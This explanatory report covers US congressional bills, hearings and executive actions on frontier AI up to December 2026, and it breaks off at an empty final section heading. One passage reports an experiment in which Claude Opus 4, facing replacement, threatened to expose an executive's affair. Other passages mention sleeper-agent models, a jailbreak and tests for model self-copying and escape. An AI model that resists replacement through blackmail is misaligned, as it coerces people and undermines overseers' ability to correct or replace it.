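# Congress and frontier AI: what developers ask of it and what legislators do

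## What Congress can do about frontier AI, and what it has done

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have pressed the United States Congress since 2023 to take their forecasts seriously and to legislate, though they disagree about what a law should contain. Members of Congress have responded with hearings, letters and dozens of bills, some of which would hold the industry back while others would help it grow. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no law regulating how companies develop the most advanced systems. Most of the government's real intervention that year came from President Donald Trump and his agencies, who relied on older laws and on agreements with the companies.

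### Frontier models and their developers

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that equals or beats the most advanced models of its day. The Center notes that this benchmark moves as models improve. Legislators want a threshold that a company can check in advance, so several bills instead define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation.

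Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. Among the American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia also develop frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The Chinese companies matter to the debate in Washington because Congress has little control over what they train at home, and opponents of regulation argue that limits on American firms would give those companies the lead.

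The bills respond to different worries, so a bill on job loss may do nothing about hacking. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center quotes, separates deliberate misuse (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon) from malfunction, which includes loss of human control over a system, and from wider social effects such as mass job loss.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stall

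Many large bills begin as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before filing a bill. A draft has no number, and no committee has to deal with it. The bipartisan House framework that Kelley (2026) described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* was at a similarly early stage in June. Its backers wanted to write existing federal AI programs into law and have federal law override state AI laws for three years.

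Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. For AI that usually means Energy and Commerce or Science, Space, and Technology in the House, and Commerce in the Senate. The chair decides whether the committee acts on the bill, and most bills get no further. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. On June 25, 2026, House Science advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would put into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Without a statute, a later administration could close the unit on its own.

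Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule. They can bring up a bill under terms that let a simple majority pass it, or under "suspension of the rules", a faster procedure that bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Other members can force a vote by gathering 218 signatures on a discharge petition, but they rarely succeed.

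The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this. Otherwise, ending debate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Both chambers then have to pass the same text, either by trading amendments or through a conference committee that writes a compromise. The president can sign the result or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Every pending bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, and sponsors have to introduce it again in the next one. The Congress that sat in 2026 ends on January 3, 2027.

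### What Congress can do without a new AI law

Hearings are the most visible of the other tools. They put witnesses on the record and teach members about a subject, but they do not oblige anyone to act. The House Science Committee (2026) held one in January on the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. Members can also study a subject at greater length, as a House task force under Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, did before publishing 66 findings on AI policy in December 2024.

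Committees can subpoena testimony and documents, but the majority party controls that power and rarely uses it against an administration of its own party. Members can send letters without the majority's support, but the recipients can ignore them. The Center for American Progress reports that several senators wrote to the administration in 2026 to ask about its unpublished arrangements for frontier models.

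Money gives Congress more leverage. An authorization, such as the one in Obernolte's CAISI bill, permits an agency to run a program and sets how much Congress may spend on it. The yearly appropriations bills supply the money, and members can write conditions into them or forbid an agency to spend on a given purpose. Agencies shut down without appropriations, so Congress has to pass something. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, is similarly hard to abandon, and members often try to attach AI measures to it that cannot get their own floor vote.

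### Restraint, direction, disclosure and promotion

Lawmakers and journalists use "regulation" for measures that would affect developers in very different ways. Four categories help to keep them apart.

| What the law does | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Limits what developers may build, use or release, or how fast | No company may release a model that can write working malware until a federal laboratory has cleared it. |
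| Direction | Lets government decide what developers build, for whom or for what purpose | Each frontier developer shall reserve 5% of its computing capacity for medical research that the Health Secretary selects. |
| Disclosure | Makes developers publish, report or submit to audit, without itself limiting what they build | A developer shall report the theft of a model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. |
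| Promotion | Helps the sector with funds or by removing rules | Data centers on federal land need no environmental review. |

Bills mix these approaches. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier developers, combines disclosure duties with a power to suspend dangerous models and a limit on state laws. A grant is a form of promotion, but it becomes direction if Congress attaches enough conditions.

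One pending proposal is even harder to classify. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) summarizes the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or jointly delay the deployment of high-risk models. The bill would formally remove a rule, but its purpose is to let companies restrain themselves. A count of bills by category would therefore be a poor measure of whether members prefer restraint to direction, and the provisions need to be read individually.

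### The record up to December 2026

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI proposals in the two chambers by mid-September. A tracker from the law firm Steptoe, which covers only selected topics, listed more than three dozen bills under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers" on August 3. Only one of them, the KIDS Act, had passed a chamber. The House approved this child-safety package, which includes rules for chatbots, on June 29. The bills on frontier models, including the FRONTIER Act, were listed as "Introduced".

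The AI measures that got further were narrower. The only enacted law on Steptoe's list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House passed two bills to help small businesses learn to use AI. None of these measures places requirements on the companies that train frontier models.

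Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The count presumably excludes the KIDS Act, which had already passed.

On September 16, the House voted 417–3 for a bill on the power costs of data centers (Scott, 2026, *House Votes 417-3 To Make AI Data Centers Cover Their Own Energy*). The headline slightly overstates the bill. According to an Associated Press summary on Broadband Breakfast, state utility regulators would have to *consider* a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of new power. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, described the vote as a tangible response to a sore point before the November midterm elections. The vote shows that a large majority can form quickly around an AI-related bill, at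 least when it addresses household electricity costs and does not regulate the models.

House members went home in mid-September and were not due back until after the midterms, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*. Their absence ruled out a House floor vote on any frontier AI bill during that time. By early December, the post-election session had produced no frontier AI statute.

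The interviews in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly explain the delay. Speaker Mike Johnson, who controls the House floor, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but would not predict that it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing near ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wanted a markup but was unsure he could get bipartisan agreement for one. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, opposed both a light-touch law and overriding the states with a weak federal standard.

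Trump opposed the whole effort. He had called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even if he threatened a veto, he might have signed a mild bill. But seven weeks before an election, Republican leaders had little reason to give floor time to a bill their own president derided.

### What the executive branch did meanwhile

The same president had by then intervened in the release of frontier models more than any of his predecessors. He had begun his term by promising to free AI from government constraints, but his approach changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software with extraordinary speed, and withheld it from the public. By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier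 of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 that would have set up a 90-day review window. R&D World reports that he canceled the signing a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that the window would slow American labs in their competition with China. On June 2 he signed an order that was nearly identical except that it allowed a review window of up to 30 days.

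The text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3 Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can do the following:

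- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- choose, together with officials, the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. The test covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Trump also added a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

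On June 12, ten days after he signed, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks before access returned, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The article criticizes officials for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

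On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes a stronger government role, in which officials had vetted the recipients. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

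The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026) objected to the secrecy that month in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers or who is allowed to see it.

In September, as the heads of leading laboratories talked openly about slowing down, Trump invited them to the White House. Six companies signed a "Super Intelligence" accord with him on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."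 Trump called the accord "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

The name came from a separate order that Trump signed the same day. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the new wording applies across the executive branch.

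A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with the industry. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that it has four members under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump said its aim was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He can create and staff such a body alone, but he cannot give it power to fine a company or forbid a release unless an existing law provides that power.

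### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

A licensing system bars the sale of a product until an official approves it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the United States acquired such a system for frontier models in the summer of 2026, although Congress never voted for it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and bases his case on the sequence. On June 12 the government showed that it could take a company's best model off the market. Two weeks later a rival delayed its launch because officials asked it to, and went ahead when they agreed. Conner reasons that developers that have watched this will treat the next "voluntary" request as an instruction.

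The administration describes its policy differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a measure to advance innovation and strengthen cyber defenses. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a social media post from the same period in which the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models. This fits poorly with Trump's September post about guardrails, in which he also boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

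Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. That seems right as a matter of policy but is less clear legally, because Trump's disclaimer covers only what section 3 of the order authorizes, and another clause preserves any authority that agencies already hold by law. Commerce acted under export law, so it did not need section 3. The legal dispute is whether export law permits these controls. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing. Transformer contends that the government used export controls for something they were never designed to do.

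The evidence for a settled system is still thin, since it covers only two companies over about a month. OpenAI may have complied out of fear, or because it shared the government's concern about what GPT-5.6 could do. Nolan reports that officials had found capabilities in the model similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic, which suggests a consistent standard of some sort, even if outsiders could not read it. The sources are not all independent, since Conner wrote both the Center's article and the later one on open questions. However, Stratfor and Transformer reached a similar view on their own, and the refusal to publish the framework makes the administration's account hard to verify.

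Conner wants the government to keep the power. He thinks that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the June action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. He asks Congress for a statute that grants a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He worries about favoritism. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate Pentagon dispute, and under secret rules a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. A developer deciding in late 2026 whether to support a federal law could compare it with what happened to Anthropic in June, when the company lost two products for weeks and had no published test that it could have passed.

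## What AI executives told Congress to expect, 2023 to 2025

The head of OpenAI asked senators to create an agency that could revoke a developer's license three years before export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Over the two years after his request, executives from both companies returned to Congress. Each predicted what AI would soon be able to do and asked for policies that made sense if the forecast was right, though the requests changed more than the forecasts did.

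### May 2023: Altman asks for a licensing agency

Sam Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He gave almost no dates for his predictions. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off and warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

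Altman was more definite about the remedy. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of a developer that broke safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computation, which several later bills used. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

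Altman's case for licensing depended on his forecast. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not see how licensing would work for such a vast tool. Altman answered that he wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, guessed that AGI might be 50 years away. A senator who believed Marcus would have had little reason to accept Altman's argument, but Marcus still supported an agency because of harms he already saw.

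Several members liked the idea. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency". Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only witness who opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI.

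The main objections were about whether an agency would work. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus warned that lawsuits can take a decade, and Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, favored strong rules but predicted that companies would "run circles around" an agency that didn't have enough money and scientists.

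Members also returned repeatedly to harms they already knew. Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and mentioned his fear that the industry could do "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear.

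### July 2023: Amodei dates the biological threat

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the same subcommittee on July 25 that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected later models to supply the rest unless developers and government put safeguards in place.

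Amodei based the timing partly on how fast the power of AI systems was growing. He measured that power by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, their speed doubled every one to two years, and the effectiveness of the algorithms doubled every year. Together, that is growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 30 to 8,000 times over his two to three years. This supports a forecast of rapid progress but not a date for a particular skill, because nobody could calculate from training power when a system would know a missing laboratory step. For that, senators had to rely on Anthropic's study, which Amodei described publicly only "at a very coarse level of detail", though he offered them private briefings.

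He made three requests:

- secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers
- require new models to pass safety tests during development and before release
- fund the science of testing, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

The short timeline influenced what Amodei asked for. In the U.S. Senate transcript of the hearing, he says he does not mind whether a new or existing agency runs the tests, provided it happens fast. He told senators to "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" for putting restraints in place. He also wanted the United States to build chip factories faster, because he thought moving production from Asia would take five to seven years and the danger might arrive in two or three. He accepted that strict tests could cause "a substantial slowdown in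 AI development" and that this might be necessary. He returned to this idea in essays in 2026.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in how Congress regulated its field, but two academics on the panel, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, also supported licensing. Both are among the best-known researchers in AI. Russell also wanted the government to make companies recall systems that broke the rules, since the threat of losing a product would push them to understand how their models work.

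Blumenthal opened the hearing by calling for an agency and a licensing regime (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He then overstated the witnesses' forecasts, telling them that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI, and he expected risks from autonomous systems to come later. Bengio said the wait could be a few years or a couple of decades.

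Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and raised the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. He agreed with Amodei about the supply chain but went further, toward decoupling from China. He was also pessimistic about his colleagues, saying he had seen plenty of talk in the Senate about restraining big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" toward a floor vote.

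### The closed forums and the Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to get around that problem with his own process. From September to December 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, where senators met executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI.

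Agreement on such a broad question committed participants to little. It was compatible with Altman's proposal for a licensing agency, IBM's proposal for rules on particular uses, and a simple duty to label AI-generated images. Because the meeting was closed, critics also could not later cite a public transcript against participants, as they could with Altman's testimony.

In May 2024 the four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended that Congress gradually raise spending on non-defense AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. It also asked committees to work out when developers should have to test frontier models before release, but did not propose an answer.

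The roadmap was a set of recommendations, not a bill, so the committees still had to settle the disputes that the forums had left open. It did not adopt the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had published in September 2023. The committees also had little time, because the roadmap came out less than six months before an election, and Republicans controlled the House. Republicans then won the Senate and the presidency, so Schumer lost control of the Senate floor in January 2025. At the July 2023 hearing, Klobuchar had warned that bipartisan work on AI could decay into partisanship and inaction unless Congress moved soon.

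### May 2025: Altman warns against prior approval

Altman returned to Congress on May 8, 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz. The committee had announced a hearing on how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance in AI (*Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Altman still expected human-level AI. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He told Cruz that the United States was ahead of China but that China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

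By 2025, Sam Altman's view of regulation had changed a great deal. He was asking for infrastructure and for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that when a senator asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a heavy-handed system of government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He differed most sharply from his fellow witnesses when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed NIST to help develop standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that the executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, all said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

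In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (2025), Goldman described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". One exception was Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, who asked Altman about OpenAI's reorganization and whether it would honor its charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025).

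Altman's explanation was competition with China, a concern he had already raised in 2023. When Welch asked him that year about the dangers of an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He had also proposed licenses only for models above a threshold and wanted to spare startups and open-source developers. His defenders can therefore argue that he never supported a broad approval system and had always opposed the kind of heavy-handed rules mentioned in the 2025 question.

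This defense is only partly convincing. In 2023 Altman proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of powerful models, and a license needed for release is a form of prior approval. He justified this by saying that much more capable systems were coming. By May 2025 those systems were closer, so his argument had become stronger. He could have told Cruz that approval would be disastrous for most models but right for the most dangerous ones.

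Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the testimony a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, was harsher and asked whether OpenAI now planned to release systems without vetting them. He was responding to a press summary that described Altman as rejecting any requirement for developers to vet their systems. But the senator had asked about government approval, a heavier requirement that a company can oppose while still testing its own products. Altman's answer about NIST is harder to defend, since standards do not by themselves give the government a veto over a release.

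Critics of the original proposal had suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Marcus warned in 2023 that a badly designed system could "keep out the little players" because only large companies could bear the cost. If that was OpenAI's motive, its change of mind is odd, because by 2025 it had more serious competitors to keep out. A likelier explanation is that a delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind. Politics probably mattered as well. In 2023 Altman was speaking to a Democratic chairman who wanted an agency, and in 2025 to Cruz, a Republican chairman who wanted fewer rules. By then OpenAI was also seeking federal relief from state AI laws, which fit more easily with Cruz's agenda than with a new licensing body.

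### June 2025: Clark and the race with China

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified on June 25, 2025, to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His forecast gave the earliest date for advanced AI. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he wrote that it could be possible to build "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asked Congress to strengthen controls on chip exports to China, fund federal testing of models through CAISI, and speed up the government's use of AI.

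The argument for export controls depends heavily on when powerful AI will arrive. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and Chinese firms had trouble making enough of their own. If powerful AI was about 18 months away, keeping chips from China could decide who built it first. If it was 15 years away, China would have time to develop its own chip industry, and the controls might encourage it to try harder.

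A short timeline also means that chip controls may not take full effect before powerful AI arrives. Clark conceded that their effects would "take time to fully materialize". He therefore emphasized enforcement, urging the government to close the loopholes that Chinese buyers were using. Members of Congress later pursued chip controls through the annual defense bill.

To show how close the competition was, Clark reported results from Anthropic's tests of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He estimated that R1 was about six months behind the American frontier when it came out in January 2025, and that the version updated in May was too. On tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the update raised R1's score from about 17 to 22 out of 100, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 also refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological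 weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Anthropic had an obvious interest in how it compared with a competitor, but Clark also reported that R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one weapons test.

Clark was equally open about a failure of Anthropic's own model. Researchers had told Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails suggesting that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the experiment was extreme and that other companies' models behaved similarly. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The experiment supports the claim about China better than the claim about managing it at home, because the American models had all shown the behavior.

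Some members focused more on the danger than on the race. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's account, in which Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opens with a clip from *The Matrix* and warns of an AI army beyond human control. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail experiment and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behavior. Clark said safety testing might help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." Wildeford called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", though he was selecting the remarks that impressed him.

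Anthropic's requests had become milder since 2023, when Amodei asked for tests that a model must pass before release. Clark asked for more federal capacity to test, and noted that under its voluntary agreement with NIST, Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models. Altman's reversal received more attention, but in these hearings neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was now asking Congress for a power to block a release.

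Clark's request for wider government use of AI would also have helped Anthropic's sales. He proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, and he noted that intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's Claude Gov models. He also recommended export restrictions on certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He presumably did not have in mind export controls like those placed on Anthropic's own models in June 2026.

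### The forecasts in December 2026

Altman's 2023 warnings are hard to assess because he attached few dates to them. His clearest warning was about the 2024 election, where he considered AI-generated disinformation a significant concern. Someone used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, but there is no good evidence that AI-generated material decided the presidential election.

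The capability part of Amodei's biological forecast held up fairly well, at least on Anthropic's own measurements. On the pathogen tests that Clark described, Claude models scored about 50 points in February 2025 and over 80 in May. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These results don't prove that AI could fill in "all the missing pieces", since answering questions is not the same as growing a pathogen in a laboratory.

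The claim about harm is harder to judge. Amodei told senators that without restraints in place by about 2025 or 2026, "we're going to have a really bad time". Congress required no safeguards, and no large-scale AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known by early December 2026. If he meant legal restraints, the prediction failed. If voluntary safeguards count, some restraints were in place, and nobody can say what would have happened without them. R1 was a partial test because anyone could download it and it refused so little, but its pathogen score was too low for it to be the highly capable, unrestrained model that Amodei feared.

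Amodei was more accurate about cyberattacks, the danger he had put second. In 2023 he suspected that AI might enable similar misuse there, and in 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos because of that risk. Trump's June order also prioritized cyber risk and left out the biological skills that Amodei had asked senators to put first.

He had also expected AI to bring "extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines" within two to three years. By late 2026 models were producing important original results in mathematics and computer security. The forecast now looks much better than it did in 2023, although results in two fields do not yet amount to "broad swaths" of science.

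Clark's forecast is still unresolved. He wrote that powerful AI *could* be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has not ended. The models of December 2026 are much nearer to a "country of geniuses" than those he described to the committee, but the phrase is a metaphor with no agreed test, so a skeptic and an enthusiast could disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

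## The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman also told Cruz that he could hardly see how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Three days later, House Republicans published a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress usually replaces the state laws with a federal rule, but this proposal contained none.

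### A ten-year ban in a tax bill

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce, put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Tech Policy Press reported that it was a subsection of a plan to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. An attempt to delete it in committee failed. The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Republicans then limited it to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the package 215–214 on May 22, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

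"Automated decision system" was defined broadly. The definition in a later Senate version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), covers any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably block, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Forty state attorneys general warned that the ban would nullify laws on deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams.

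The House vote is weak evidence of support for the ban, because members were voting on the whole tax package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and later said she had not known the ban was in the bill. She promised to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the ban intact.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that mainly concern non-budgetary policy out of such bills, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken that rule.

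Cruz therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal money. His first version would have barred states that regulate AI from a roughly $42 billion program to extend internet access. He then added $500 million in new funds and applied the condition to states that accepted any of that money. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, ruled that the provision could stay in the bill, according to CFO Dive. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the ban for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that the decision had shocked him.

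The condition could still have cost states far more than their share of the $500 million. If a state took any of that money and then enforced an AI law, the Commerce Department could have reclaimed its grant from the older fund too. Under an earlier wording, even states that refused the new money might have been at risk, but Cruz clarified the text after the parliamentarian reopened her decision.

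The change also affected which states the ban would reach. California and New York could have refused the money and kept their laws, so the new version was much weaker than the House ban as a way of stopping California. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which expected similar amounts from the broadband program. The money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget but 0.3 percent of New York's. The offer would therefore have tempted poorer, rural and mostly Republican states, which were less likely to regulate AI in the first place.

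### The deal and the vote

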